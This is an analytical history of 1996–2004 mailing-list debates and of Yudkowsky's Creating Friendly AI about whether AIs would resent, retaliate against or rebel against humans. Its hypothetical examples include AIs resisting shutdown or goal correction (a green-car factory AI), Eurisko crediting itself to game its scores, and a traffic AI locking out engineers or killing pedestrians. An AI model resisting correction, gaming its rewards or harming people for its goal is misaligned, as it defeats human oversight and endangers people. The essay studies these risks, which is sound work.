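In the third and fourth steps, an AI that found one lie would have reason to doubt whatever else the same people had told it. The argument doesn't require the AI to feel grateful, and it improves on the "sea of resentment" of 1996, where a restrained machine simply became angry. However, it applies only to an AI designed to treat its goals as claims that its makers might have got wrong. The malaria program, for example, could discover that its programmers had lied about everything and still keep looking for a cure.

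The argument also supports honesty more than friendship. An engineer with no affection for the AI could still tell it the truth because lying would spoil the design, and a devoted engineer could still make a fatal error. Lorrey added that caution is not hostility, since he would trust few of his friends with his car or his guns. Yudkowsky had no good answer to this, though he did say that an AI smart enough to reprogram itself would make no mistakes, while one that was not smart enough would know it and help its programmers add safeguards. Zero Powers called that "a very thin line of 'what-ifs'", and the doubt was justified, because a mind can easily be clever enough to alter itself but not clever enough to notice that it has done so badly.

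### Buying a robot

Late in September Molloy took a simpler view: "The robot is mine because I bought it." Atkins replied that to a robot near or above the human level, this would sound like the "mouthings of slave-holder", and that people do not buy and sell conscious beings of that kind. She also denied that ownership would bring safety. She said nobody can program humans to be always friendly, and she thought the chances with truly smart robots were far worse. Some measures would make friendliness more likely, she said, but there were "utterly no guarantees".

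The comparison with humans is weak evidence here. Parents and governments can't program people because nobody writes a child's desires, but somebody does write a seed AI. Showing that the programmers will fail would take another argument, and Lias's worry about definitions is a better start. That worry can support her conclusion that there is no insurance. Molloy replied that others had been buying and selling Molloy's own intellectual output for years, which confuses selling one's work with selling oneself. Molloy also said "We won't know until we try", but Atkins had been talking about what might happen if people tried and got it wrong.

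Leitl thought ownership was impossible for a different reason. He wrote that a robot able to protect its owner from superhuman enemies would have to be flexible and unpredictable, because enemies could exploit anything predictable. On this argument, the qualities that make the robot powerful also make it less friendly. But a machine's aims can be reliable even when its methods are unpredictable. Someone playing a chess program, for example, can't foresee its moves but knows that they are aimed at winning.

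### "It's name is Legion"

Leitl's main objection to all these schemes was that their proponents imagined one AI with one character. He expected AIs to "radiate", the biologists' term for one species diversifying into many, and to vary vastly in complexity. "It's name is Legion," he wrote. When Molloy proposed breeding from the friendliest, Leitl answered that only one AI would count at first, the one that took off through self-improvement and wiped out its competitors. It would radiate only after that.

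Yudkowsky asked why an AI would diversify. He could think of no supergoal that would make diversification a useful subgoal, whether the AI wanted to be friendly, to survive, to be happy or to bring about some state of the physical world. He thought it would need an explicit drive to reproduce and diversify at its own expense. Leitl replied that no such goal was necessary, because anything that has to "copy things imperfectly in face of limited resources" is already in a Darwinian situation, whatever it wants.

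Yudkowsky had asked for a motive, but Leitl, like Hanson in 1998, was describing a process. Yudkowsky's question also overlooked copying. A mind with a fixed goal rarely benefits from diversifying, but it often benefits from copying itself. The malaria program, for example, could work faster on a thousand computers than on one, and its copies would form the population in Leitl's argument.

Leitl's argument also needs inherited differences between copies, and whether these arise depends on how accurately the machine copies itself. Suppose that each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of an unnoticed change in its goals. A billion copies would then include about a thousand altered ones. If an independent check missed only one in a million of those changes, the expected number of undetected altered copies would fall to 0.001. Leitl thought it "ridiculous" to suppose that a mind could keep out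 mutants indefinitely, whether they arose inside it or came from elsewhere. Biological copying gives his view some support, but a machine could check its copies against a master copy, which no animal has ever done with its offspring's genes.

Leitl had written that the first AI would copy itself "(sexually)" all over the network, and Molloy asked, "Now who's anthropomorphizing?" Leitl answered, in a message quoted in Molloy's next reply, that he had been thinking of a Petri dish, in which the lowest common denominator of life makes mutated copies of itself. This is a fair defence of the argument about copying.

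Leitl also reasoned by imagining himself in the AI's place. He wrote that early AIs in the network would probably kill everyone "just to be on the safe side", and that he would do the same "if I was in their place", as a threatened nonhuman without evolved empathy. Atkins asked why they would bother once nobody could harm them, and what would rule out compassion for another intelligent species. Leitl's imagined machine lacked human empathy but still had a human fear of death. A machine without that fear might still remove threats to its goal, but that prediction depends on the goal, which Leitl had not specified.

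Leitl also wrote that an AI could gain nothing from dealing with humans, apart from the atoms in their bodies. Atkins replied that if that were true, every human being should work to make sure that nobody ever built one. She was careful not to offer this as evidence that Leitl was wrong, and said on that question only that she was not yet willing to believe that competition for survival was all a superintelligence could come up with.

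### Lee Corbin and the ungrateful circuit

By the following spring, other subscribers were also making Yudkowsky's criticism. In the thread *Keeping AI at bay*, Leitl wrote that he did not care what AIs wanted, so long as they were big, fast and growing exponentially with agendas of their own. Yudkowsky (2001) replied to this point with three links to his new text. A few days later Damien Sullivan, who had argued in 1996 that "better" needs a scale, made a joke about circuits.

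Researchers had used an evolutionary program to design a circuit on a reconfigurable chip. The circuit worked very well, but only within a narrow range of temperatures, and a part that was not connected to anything apparently helped it work. Sullivan imagined being an AI evolved in this way. He wrote that he might not thank his creators, because he would have hoped for tidy modules but would instead be as big a mess as a human, and unable even to make backups.

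Lee Corbin called this a "very common error". Emotions like Sullivan's "simply do not happen unless they're designed or evolved somehow", he wrote, and the hardest part was giving up the intuition that intelligence always comes with survival attitudes. He argued that an explorer who found intelligent life on another planet should expect it to have emotions of some kind because it would have evolved, but an artificial intelligence need not have evolved.

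Corbin states the criticism clearly, but Sullivan had said "evolved AI", which Corbin's own exception covers. Corbin seems to have recognized the type of mistake before reading the details. He could have objected more narrowly that selecting circuits for how well they perform a task rewards performance on that task, whereas human resentment evolved among animals that lived together and could cheat one another. The word "evolved" covers both processes, but only the second gives much reason to expect ingratitude. Sullivan doubted that such an AI would matter much, because a "cryptic mess of intelligent code" would find it hard to improve itself.

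Elsewhere in the thread, Atkins returned to the old hope of moral growth. He thought that valuing other sentient beings grows out of intelligence and does not depend on a biological origin. John Marlow answered that serial killers are reputedly very intelligent, and that people value creatures less the further below humans they rank, from monkeys down to bacteria. If he was right about serial killers, they are the kind of counterexample the list had already considered in 1996. The ranking of creatures, like Vinge's comparison with animals, is evidence only about human sympathies.

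### Masters and slaves

In February 2002 a discussion of the economics of *Star Trek* led to a thread called *Revolting AI*. Alex Ramonsky argued that people have time for science and art only if somebody else does the dirty work, and that older civilizations used human slaves for this while we use machines. "Slaves have a history of revolting," Ramonsky added, and wondered whether AI would do the same. Simon McClenahan (2002) replied that if an AI is capable of revolt, it would be unethical to design and enforce a master-slave relationship.

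McClenahan's rule bases a moral conclusion on a forecast of revolt, but a machine could revolt without anyone having wronged it. If the malaria program locked out its operators to stop them from switching it off, that would be a revolt in practice, even if the program felt nothing. A machine could also suffer in its work and never revolt, because its makers had given it no way to or had made it want to obey. Whether servitude wrongs a machine presumably depends on whether it is conscious and has interests of its own, while rebellion depends on its goals and opportunities. Human slaves were conscious, had their own plans and hated their condition, so the moral and practical questions had the same answer for them, and the slavery analogy extends this to machines without argument.

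Ramonsky asked what McClenahan would do if he told his computer to do the accounts and it refused because it was playing the video game Quake. Yudkowsky answered by quoting his own Friendly AI pages: "Building a mind is not like building a tool." Unlike a tool, which serves its user's purpose, a mind can act on a purpose of its own. That explains how a computer could refuse, but leaves open whether its purpose would be playing Quake or doing the accounts.

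McClenahan would reason with the computer first, since it might be right to play Quake, and would switch it off or destroy it if reasoning failed. He thought the risk of wrongly enslaving something was too great, so he preferred to treat all machines as if they had rights, and he openly called this anthropomorphization. The policy is defensible under uncertainty because it requires only a view about which mistake would be worse, not a belief about what machines feel. Richard Steven Hack didn't believe in rights at all, but he similarly thought AIs should be as free as anybody else. He expected trouble mainly from ignorance, and recalled a novel in which an AI attacks the crew of a space station because it takes them for parasites, then stops when it learns that they are sentient. That ending depends on the AI already caring about sentient beings and being wrong only about the facts.

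Colin Hales wanted to replace the analogy of masters and slaves with one of guardians. He suggested that AIs might treat people as considerate people treat those with intellectual disabilities, by listening to them, setting limits without locking them up, and helping when things go wrong. He pointed to the sentient spaceships in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, which quietly steer human affairs towards good outcomes, and found the prospect both comforting and belittling. Hales added a condition that most of these analogies lacked, "if we design them correctly". Leitl did not think anyone could. His argument drew on evolution rather than the history of slavery. He held that strategies that evolve against one another are unpredictable, so an AI cannot be both docile and powerful, and "if you've built a powerful AI, you've built a dangerous one".

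The moral question is hardest for the machines least likely to revolt. Ramonsky had tentatively defined slavery as making someone act against their will for your benefit, and complained that this would cover every reluctant schoolchild. McClenahan answered that school is for the child's own good. By Ramonsky's definition, a machine that wanted only to do the accounts would not be a slave. *PHIL* (1999), a post to the list three years earlier, had asked whether it is ethical to create special-purpose minds. It described the ethics as fairly clear for minds that can choose their own agendas, and much less clear for a program that could pass for a person in conversation but had major constraints built in. If Yudkowsky's replies about boredom, debt and control are right, a contented servant is easier to build, but they don't address whether anyone should build one.

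## 2001: the case against human analogy in Creating Friendly AI

During the quarrels of September 2000, Yudkowsky put aside a paper on building AI to write what he expected to be a "small subpaper" on friendliness, which took him eight months. In *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*, Yudkowsky (2001) released a draft for comment on 18 April and reported that it was more than twice as long as the rest of the paper. The Singularity Institute published the finished version in June as *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*.

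Most of the book is about how to design an AI's goals, but Chapter 4, "Beyond Anthropomorphism", first argues against the human comparisons that Yudkowsky had been answering one at a time on the lists. He called anthropomorphic thinking "the curse of futurists" and attributed it to built-in instincts for guessing what other minds will do. Humans were the only intelligent beings our ancestors had to deal with, so these instincts still operate when the other mind isn't human. He argued that personal philosophies make the problem worse. Someone who thinks romantic love is the meaning of life, for example, will quickly find reasons why every AI must fall in love.

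This explains why people make the mistake. To show that any particular forecast is false, Yudkowsky also needed a claim about where human traits come from.

### Pizza does not grow on palm trees

A complex functional adaptation is a trait with several parts that work together. When somebody punches a person, the heart speeds up, adrenaline flows, the hands close and the stance shifts, all without conscious thought. The glossary of *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* explains how evolution builds such a trait. One useful mutation spreads until nearly everybody has it. A second mutation that helps only in bodies with the first can then spread in turn, and so on over a great many generations. Yudkowsky wrote that traits of this kind no more appear spontaneously in source code than pizza starts growing on palm trees. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

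1. Anger, resentment and the desire for status each consist of many parts that fit together.
2. Such parts do not come together by chance, so some process has to assemble them.
3. In humans, natural selection did so, among ancestors who competed for food, mates and rank.
4. A seed AI has no such ancestors, and its programmers need not write the parts.
5. An AI will therefore lack these traits unless someone or something else puts them there.

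Creating Friendly AI gives a reason that Yudkowsky's reply to Zero Powers lacked for expecting that a machine would not feel bored or exploited. Very few possible programs contain working machinery for resentment, so a program is extremely unlikely to be resentful unless something makes it so.

However, the argument applies only to complicated traits. The malaria program would need no special machinery to avoid being switched off. Step 5 also allows for any process that could assemble the parts. Yudkowsky discussed programmers and evolution at length but said little about learning from human examples.

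The premise counts against hopeful forecasts as much as fearful ones. A short companion article, *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), treats both as errors. People who assume that an AI will have human vices will guard against the wrong malfunctions, which the article compares to charging at a locked door and finding it ajar. Those who expect human virtues won't build them in, even though sympathy and common sense are also complex and won't appear on their own.

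The same theory implies that people are much alike. A mutation has to be nearly universal before others can build on it, so everyone ends up with the same basic emotions. Yudkowsky wanted to use this similarity. In June 2002 he told SL4 that the book's main question was how to make sure that it doesn't matter who the programmers are, not whether AIs would "turn on us and kill us". He proposed that the AI work backwards from its programmers' moral judgements to the emotions behind them that all humans share, and build its own morality from those. But resentment is as widely shared as sympathy, so the AI would need a standard for choosing between them. He suggested that it could strengthen the altruistic emotions in its model and see whether the programmers recognized the result as a better philosophy, which means that at that stage, at least, it would still matter who they were.

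### What a machine would have to learn before it hit back

Yudkowsky's main example in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* is a person punching an AI in the nose. He chose retaliation because it is easy to explain and obviously human. A very young AI would notice an unexpected bad event, focus on it, and perhaps conclude, "I'd better not stand here next time."

A footnote divides the punch into seven links, from the attacker's unknown motive, through the decision to punch, to the damage. The infant AI picks the only link it both understands and controls, the position of its own nose. A slightly older AI knows that people usually move for a purpose, so it realizes that the fist would follow if it moved its nose. It could try to block the fist, change the person's decision or remove the motive behind it. It might also ask whether it should be punching itself in the nose every so often. Once a programmer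 had explained that it should not, it might politely ask the attacker to stop wanting to punch it.

Hurting a human, considered by itself, achieves nothing the AI wants, so hitting back isn't an obvious response to any of this. Yudkowsky compared hitting back to changing your shirt when you hear a fire alarm.

He then imagined an AI that controls a city's traffic. Its goal is to reduce congestion, which requires a good model of the traffic and at least 512 gigabytes of memory to run it. Someone who hates the AI removes one gigabyte. The AI can predict that it will model traffic less well and that congestion will probably get worse, but it has no reason to think that the person was attacking *it* rather than the memory or the city's traffic control. It may distinguish its own workings from the outside world, but this distinction need not matter to it any more than the one between memory and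 disk space.

The AI would have to learn several more things before it could think of retaliating. It would need to know what people count as "the AI". It would need the idea, perhaps learned from playing chess, of an opponent who wants to frustrate its goals. It would also have to understand why "tit for tat", the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move, can succeed, and know that people hesitate to hit those who hit back. Even then it might misjudge the situation, because a crowd that saw a machine punch a human would probably want to destroy the machine. Yudkowsky suggested that a programmer should punch the attacker instead.

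The example shows well how many ideas a reaction that feels simple depends on. It is weaker as a forecast, because Yudkowsky expected a seed AI to have read large archives of the Internet, which contain thousands of hints that people hit back. The traffic AI also doesn't need any of these ideas to defend its memory. It knows that it models traffic worse with 511 gigabytes than with 512, so after the first theft it might lock the machine room, much as it would send cars around a burst water main. If the lock trapped an engineer inside, the AI would have harmed someone without any concept of an enemy.

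### A reflex or a subgoal

People on the lists usually replied to arguments like this that once an AI found retaliation useful, it would rewrite itself to retaliate automatically, because instinct is faster than reasoning. Yudkowsky had had this conversation so often that he wanted to "drive a stake through the heart" of it.

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* first argues from hardware speed that an AI would gain little from a built-in reflex to retaliate. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so a person in a fight has time for only a few mental steps in a row, and evolution had to prepare the response in advance. A processor of the time could take two billion steps a second. If the AI had already worked out why retaliation served its goals, it could repeat that reasoning in far less time than it needed to move an arm or think of something to say. Yudkowsky estimated that a reflex would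 be 0.01% faster than reasoning, or perhaps 1%.

The reflex's drawback is that it also triggers retaliation when reasoning would have prevented it. To compare the two using invented figures, suppose that 1,000 people a year tamper with the traffic AI, which can retaliate by locking them out of its controls for a month. Of these people, 900 are vandals, and retaliating against each one saves drivers 10 hours of delay. The other 100 are engineers doing repairs, and retaliating against each one adds 200 hours of delay. Suppose also, generously, that a response that is 1% faster is worth 1% more whenever it is right.

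| Design | Hours saved, 900 vandals | Hours saved, 100 engineers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoned retaliation | 9,000 | 0 | 9,000 |
| Reflex, 0.01% faster | 9,000.9 | −20,000 | −10,999.1 |
| Reflex, 1% faster | 9,090 | −20,000 | −10,910 |

The AI would keep the reasoning even if there were far fewer engineers. The reflex is faster, but it saves only a tenth of an hour per vandal, so a single engineer among 2,000 vandals would cancel the gain. Even if the AI mistook one engineer in ten for a vandal, the reasoning would still save 7,000 hours.

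The AI compares the options in hours of delay because delay is what it currently cares about. A future version that valued retaliation for its own sake would prefer the reflex, but the present version makes the choice. Yudkowsky gave a similar answer to the question he heard most often, which was whether a subgoal such as curiosity could replace the supergoal because the AI found it more interesting. He replied that "interesting" here implies a second standard for choosing goals, and asked how the AI had acquired that standard.

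All of this assumes that the AI decides whether to have the reflex, but a reflex might also develop by accident. Yudkowsky called this habituation and deliberately illustrated it with an error that no human would make. For eight weeks, a programmer asks the AI for the time, always between 6:22 and 6:53 in the evening. One day the programmer asks at 7:13, and the AI answers "Six-thirteen PM" because it is in the habit of starting with six. Yudkowsky thought that an AI would regard such habits as faults and try to prevent them, and that many harmless slips would come to light before a dangerous one. That is plausible for a habit that produces obviously wrong answers, but a habit of shutting out everyone who touched the memory would look correct until the first engineer arrived.

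### Goals without an "I" at the centre

Retaliation was one example, but the human trait that mattered most to Yudkowsky's project was selfishness, by which he meant any goal system that revolves around its owner. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* he wrote that human goals have much the same structure in everyone, with each person filling in their own name for "I". Natural selection produced this arrangement because it acts mainly on individuals. Even kindness to children and allies evolved because it helped the kind person's own genes.

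*Creating Friendly AI* illustrates the alternative to a humanlike mind with a scene in which someone points at a young AI and says, "Look at that!" The AI turns around to see what is behind it. When asked about its own welfare, it replies, "The welfare of what?" An older AI would understand the question but find it no more persuasive.

Yudkowsky argued that if self-reference made a mind value itself, an AI would value the part that does the referring, its goal system, and not the whole machine. Humans value the whole person because the whole person reproduces. He also distinguished being useful from having value in itself. Many of his plans depended on his computer, but its welfare was not one of his goals.

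On this account, an unselfish AI differs from a saint who has overcome temptation because the AI has no temptation to overcome. The comparison with slavery fails for the same reason, as Yudkowsky had told Lorrey.

An AI might still resist being switched off. In a later chapter, Yudkowsky listed survival among the subgoals that would serve many different supergoals, an idea that AI theorists later developed into a general thesis. He added that a typical goal system would only require *some* capable entity with its goals to exist, even one newly arrived from the star Aldebaran. Such an AI would therefore step aside for a better copy, which most humans would not do. But if it were the only copy, it would resist being switched off much as a human would resist being killed.

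Yudkowsky was particularly worried that someone might deliberately make an AI selfish. Other instincts limit human selfishness, and few people knowingly ruin everybody around them for a small gain. An AI whose only supergoal was its own value would have no such limits, and he wrote that it would be selfish the way "a bacterium is selfish".

### Pain, pleasure and the wirehead

Yudkowsky often heard the argument that any superintelligence would maximize its own pleasure because nothing else is rational. He answered in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* by examining what pain and pleasure do. Pain discourages us from repeating whatever hurt, signals that the body is damaged, and forces us to attend to the problem.

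He thought that an AI could do all of this by reasoning. Suppose it is crossing a room, gets distracted, slips on a banana peel and breaks a toe. It could work out that the distraction delayed it, and give less weight to whatever drew its attention away and more to the part that was prompting it to look at the floor. It could also conclude that walking on the broken toe would make it harder to cross other rooms. It could even improve on pain and pleasure by refining a method that had failed but come close. Even without reflecting on itself, it could treat each failed action as evidence that the action doesn't lead to the goal.

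This shows that a mind can learn without pain, but not that AIs will. The robot Moravec described in 1989 learned from success and trouble messages, and engineers might well choose his design because it is easier to build. The AI Yudkowsky describes already understands its own mistakes, but its builders may need a cruder way to teach it before it can do that.

A subtler form of the claim holds that whatever part of a system reports success becomes its real goal. This is the fear of wireheading, in which an agent pursues its own reward signal instead of the goal that the signal was supposed to track. The name comes from science fiction, where addicts run a current into the pleasure centres of their brains. Yudkowsky gave three replies:

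- The part that notices success can be an ordinary conscious thought, and need not be an automatic signal like pleasure.
- If an AI confused success with a counter that records it, it might equally confuse the counter with its beliefs about the counter, and there is no obvious place for this to stop.
- An AI judges possible futures by its present goals. If it foresaw a future in which it was full of pleasure because its goal system had broken down, it would think not "Oh boy!" but "Uh oh".

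The argument depends mainly on the third reply, and whether that reply succeeds depends on how the machine makes choices. Suppose the malaria program has a counter that goes up by one for every patient it cures, and it can either cure a million people or set the counter to a billion and cure nobody. It will cure the million if its rule is to choose the action it predicts will cure the most people, but it will change the counter if its rule is to choose the action it predicts will produce the highest reading. Both versions predict the results correctly, so more intelligence would not make the second behave like the first. The second reply doesn't help either, because the rule specifies the counter, so the confusion can stop at the counter.

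Yudkowsky gave a real example, Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat described in 1983. It discovered new rules of thumb, scored them for usefulness and could rewrite its own code. One rule quickly earned almost the highest possible score. Lenat found that whenever the program made a valuable conjecture, this rule added its own name to the list of discoverers. He had to put part of the code where the program could not change it. Yudkowsky called this the oldest problem in Friendly AI, but he did not think that sealing off the code would work for long in an AI meant to improve itself. He expected a more mature AI to foresee the damage and avoid it.

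Eurisko had no feelings, so fear of wireheading can't be merely a projection of human pleasure-seeking. Yudkowsky partly conceded this later in the chapter, allowing that a malfunctioning AI was more likely to start valuing something inside itself, such as a measure of success, than to start valuing a tadpole in a puddle.

### Markets and friends

Some thinkers argued that a society of selfish AIs would outcompete a society of Friendly ones, just as capitalist countries had outperformed communist ones. They seemed to assume that Friendly AIs would share everything equally. Yudkowsky replied in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* that AIs with a common goal could give more resources to the best thinkers if that produced better results. They could also trade, compete or act selfishly towards one another whenever this served the goal, while selfish AIs could use only arrangements that gave each participant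 a private reason to take part. Human economies rely on self-interest because they have to work with human motives.

Yudkowsky also doubted that many AIs must think better than one. He argued that people form teams partly because nobody can build a bigger person, and that nobody would give ten chimpanzees a job too hard for one human.

Yudkowsky was right about efficiency, provided that the AIs share a goal and can trust one another to keep it. But the more efficient society does not always win, since a selfish AI might seize what the others have built. He also argued that even if selfish AIs were more efficient, a responsible builder should "take the performance hit and be done with it". Some builders would refuse, for the competitive reasons Vinge had given in 1993.

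Yudkowsky rejected the human comparison on friendship, but he also worked out when it holds. It makes sense to stay on good terms with people who can hurt you or have something you want. He thought this would be true for a Friendly AI, for an AI that wanted to build a 200-foot cheesecake, and even for one that wanted to exterminate humanity. Any of them, if intelligent enough, would discover the value of alliances for itself. This depends on rough equality of power, which would last while AIs were near the human level and took part in human society, and would end once they could wipe us out.

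Human loyalty can outlast a friend's immediate usefulness. Yudkowsky suggested that people evolved to stand by their friends in bad times because a friend who seems useless today may unexpectedly become valuable later. People also prefer loyal allies and are fairly good at spotting fair-weather friends, so loyalty attracted better allies. An AI would not develop this kind of loyalty just by reasoning about its interests. Programmers would have to build it in, and he saw no reason why "be friendly to humans if they were kind to you" would be easier to build than "be friendly to humans". The conditional version also carries the risk that a powerful AI would return the kindness by giving humanity 1% of the galaxy and keeping the rest.

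This undermines Lorrey's proposal that a young AI would solve people's problems in return for computing power and autonomy. The arrangement might work well for years, but it would reveal little about what the AI would do once it no longer needed anything from us, because the cheesecake builder and the exterminator would both keep the bargain while they were weak.

### The candidate who believes his own promises

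Yudkowsky next examined the human trait of self-serving belief in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*. He imagined four equally able candidates for chief of a tribe twenty thousand years ago. The first admits he wants the perks. The second wants to serve the tribe and says she expects to do about as well as anyone else. The third also wants to serve the tribe, and sincerely but wrongly believes he would do far better than the others. The fourth wants the perks and lies about her abilities.

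Nobody has a reason to back the first candidate, the second has nothing special to promise, and the tribe is good at detecting liars like the fourth. The third wins because he can honestly make large promises. Over many generations, this favours people who sincerely overrate themselves. An AI has no such history, so Yudkowsky thought it was as likely to bias its beliefs in favour of a randomly chosen tadpole as in favour of itself. Using artificial evolution to build the AI would not change this by itself. A program bred for chess would develop an instinct to preserve pawns, not its own life. To breed self-serving beliefs, programmers would have to recreate a setting with cooperation and competition, lying and truth-telling, and some equivalent of a face that gives liars away.

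He thought only extraordinary recklessness could produce such a setting, but a company could create a milder one by testing many versions of a program and keeping whichever one customers trust most. A version that overrated its own answers might win for the same reason as the third candidate, especially if the company could catch outright lies.

Yudkowsky's safety plans relied on the assumption that an AI would lack self-serving bias. He proposed giving a young AI strict rules, such as never hiding its thoughts from its programmers. The AI could drop these rules once it was far more intelligent than a human, with a margin for error. He would not have trusted a person with such a rule, because people who find a rule inconvenient soon decide that they have outgrown it. An AI without the bias might misjudge its intelligence a little, but the inconvenience of the rule would not push its estimate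 upwards. If the AI did have the bias, the exception would probably be the first part of the rule to fail.

### Rebellion

In the April draft, Yudkowsky had called the section on revolt "Anthropomorphic political rebellion is just plain silly". *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* retitled it "Anthropomorphic Political Rebellion is Absurdity". As he had on the list, he traced revolt to instincts that evolved in groups where rank affected who ate and who found the best mates. An AI that went wrong might do things that people would consider hostile, he argued, but it would have no "hidden, burning resentment". He guaranteed that even an AI that set out to exterminate humanity would not first make a speech about how humans, like the dinosaurs, had had their time.

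By this standard, his December 1996 warning about "a sea of resentment" was also absurd. In 2001 he still opposed forcing rules on an AI, but mainly because programmers would have to keep adding safeguards to protect a rule that the rest of the AI's mind did not support.

A machine can also resist its makers without resenting them. *What is Friendly AI?* describes a factory AI whose supergoal is to paint cars green. When the managers decide they want red cars and try to change the goal, the AI predicts that it would then paint fewer cars green, so it tries to stop them. It would even resist attempts to make it less certain of its goals, since that might also lead to red cars. The article's remedy is to design the AI from the start to treat its goals as guesses about what its makers want, which they can correct.

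### Harm without hatred

Yudkowsky did not think he had shown AI to be safe. He wrote in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* that Hollywood had taught people to worry about "exactly the wrong things". The best example is in a footnote to the story of the stolen memory. In a Friendly AI, preventing congestion would be a subgoal of helping people get where they want to go. If programmers made preventing congestion a supergoal instead, the AI might run over pedestrians to speed up traffic. It would be a traffic controller "to whom it has never occurred that running over pedestrians is bad", rather than a fanatic.

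Everything in the chapter could be true of this machine, which kills people without anger, selfishness, pride or any wish to rebel. The argument from complex adaptations therefore rules out one cause of harm but leaves at least two others. An AI may hurt people as a means to its goal, or because its goal doesn't include avoiding harm to them. The argument even implies that the second is more likely, because concern for pedestrians is itself a complex human trait that won't appear unless somebody builds it in.

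Yudkowsky distinguished two kinds of story about wishes that go wrong. In the "diabolic" kind, a resentful servant twists an order to suit itself. In the "golemic" kind, the servant doesn't understand what the speaker meant, like a golem that digs a ditch ten miles long. He thought most worries about AI were of the diabolic kind and therefore anthropomorphic. The traffic controller doesn't quite fit either kind. It may understand that its makers would be horrified, but their horror has no bearing on its goal of reducing congestion.

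A later chapter repeats the point on a larger scale. In its example, someone asks an AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about prime numbers, and the AI turns the solar system into computers to work on it, killing everyone. Yudkowsky thought that only "sheer gibbering stupidity" would lead anyone to make the proof an AI's only supergoal. The person asking wants the proof, but not enough to kill six billion people for it, and that limit is lost when a human subgoal becomes a machine's supergoal. But the traffic controller results from the same mistake, and a sensible city might make it.

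He was also reassured by the AI's intelligence, arguing that an AI able to convert the solar system would be able to notice that destroying it isn't Friendly. That is a good reason to expect fewer blunders from an AI that already has Friendliness as a goal. The traffic controller, which lacked that goal, could notice the same fact and proceed anyway.

### "Punch back" in the library

Yudkowsky had argued that a young AI could not hit back as quickly as a human, because it would first have to work out what retaliation was for. In another footnote, he admitted "a genuine possibility" that a fairly stupid AI could quickly find the answer "punch back" in its memories of human literature. But with so little sense of context, he thought, the AI would probably imitate humans badly. It might try to strangle the attacker, or burst into tears and complain that the attacker no longer loved it.

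This concession matters more than its place in a footnote suggests. The chapter's central premise is that complicated human behaviour appears in a machine only if someone or something puts it there, and a library of human stories could do that. Human anger evolved through natural selection, and writers have since described in great detail how angry people act. A machine that learned to reproduce those descriptions could behave angrily even though nobody had programmed it to and it had no evolutionary history of conflict. It might not feel anything, but it could still harm people.

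Yudkowsky treated this kind of copying as a symptom of low intelligence that would disappear with better understanding. But a more capable imitator might simply copy more accurately, punching where a human would punch instead of bursting into tears. Better understanding would stop the copying only if the machine had another goal that punching interfered with, as the traffic controller in the table above does. The footnote also undermines his guarantee about speeches, because fiction contains plenty of machines that tell humanity its time is over, and an AI that could learn "punch back" from its reading could learn those speeches too.

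The exception was probably small for the AI he planned to build by hand, and larger for one that copied more from people. Later readers could easily miss it. A summary of the book posted on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, states that the machinery behind retaliation "would not exist in AI unless explicitly programmed in", and omits the footnote.

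## 2001 to 2004: from hostile or kindly machines to indifferent ones

In 2001, Yudkowsky used the traffic controller that runs over pedestrians as an example of one careless design. By May 2004, in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), he regarded something like it as the usual result of building a self-improving AI without first solving the problem of its goals. He wrote that the Earth was currently scheduled to vanish in "a puff of tiny smiley faces". He now feared a machine that would use people, along with the rest of the planet, as raw material for something nobody would want. It would do so without having a grudge against people or having morally outgrown them.

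*Creating Friendly AI* had already argued against the assumption that an AI would hold a grudge against humans. Yudkowsky took longer to give up the idea that a sufficiently intelligent machine would discover what is right and do it.

### An even chance

In March 1999 Yudkowsky told the Extropians list that predicting how the Powers would treat us was "a fifty-fifty coinflip". He still thought the Powers offered the best chance of a happy outcome, about ten times higher than all the alternatives together, even after allowing for everything that had to happen first.

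The odds of good treatment mattered little to his plans at the time, as an example with invented figures illustrates. If the necessary steps have a 40% chance of happening, and good treatment is then a coinflip, this route offers a 20% chance of a good future. If all the other routes together offer 2%, the odds of good treatment could fall from one in two to one in twenty before the other routes were just as promising. Anyone who accepts these figures has little reason to study what the machine will want, because almost any answer leads to the same decision. But the comparison treats the other routes' chances as fixed, and more work on those routes might have improved them.

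A subscriber called den Otter wanted a spacecraft, and perhaps a colony on Mars, to escape to when the trouble started. Yudkowsky replied that there was effectively no chance that some people would become superhuman with their selves intact while the rest died. He reasoned that anyone whose self survived would not kill everybody else. This is a fair guess about most people, but a single exception would make it wrong.

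On the same day, in a reply to Crocker, Yudkowsky wrote that even mature Powers might be "sensitive to the initial conditions". If they were, they would not all arrive at the same ethics, and it would matter a great deal who built the first one, but he did not yet draw that conclusion. In January 2000 he was still arguing that without Powers humanity would die in a nanotechnology war. His correspondent had admitted a 50% chance that life after the Singularity would be very pleasant, and Yudkowsky asked in what sense AI was *not* something to be excited about.

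At this stage he did not think a disaster for humans was necessarily a disaster overall. His strategy document *The Plan to Singularity*, announced in September 1999, defined failure as any event that "sterilizes Earth and destroys all intelligent life in the Solar System". A machine that killed every human and carried on would not count as a failure under this definition, since the machine would itself be intelligent. According to a note later added to the document, much of it became obsolete when the Singularity Institute began in July 2000.

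### Memory and record

In 2004 Yudkowsky wrote that at sixteen he had made "one hell of a huge philosophical blunder" about morality, which led him to think he need only build a powerful self-improving process and let it run. He did not acknowledge a problem, he wrote, until he was twenty. Going by the birth date in *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, he was twenty from September 1999 to September 2000. His posts fit this fairly well. In January 2000 he was still urging people to be excited, and that autumn, just after he turned twenty-one, he told the list that an AI would be friendly because its programmers had made it so.

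Yudkowsky's autobiographical posts from 2008, now on the discussion site LessWrong, give a later date. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he recalls looking back in late 2002 at his AI proposals of 1997 and realizing what they "really would have done". Both dates can be right, because he could accept at twenty that programmers might have to supply a machine's goals and still need two or three more years to see that his earlier designs would have been lethal. The 2008 posts describe the Friendly AI of 2001 as a contingency plan in case life turned out to have no meaning. The thread of September 2000 confirms this, since he said there that an objective morality, if one existed, would replace whatever the programmers had suggested.

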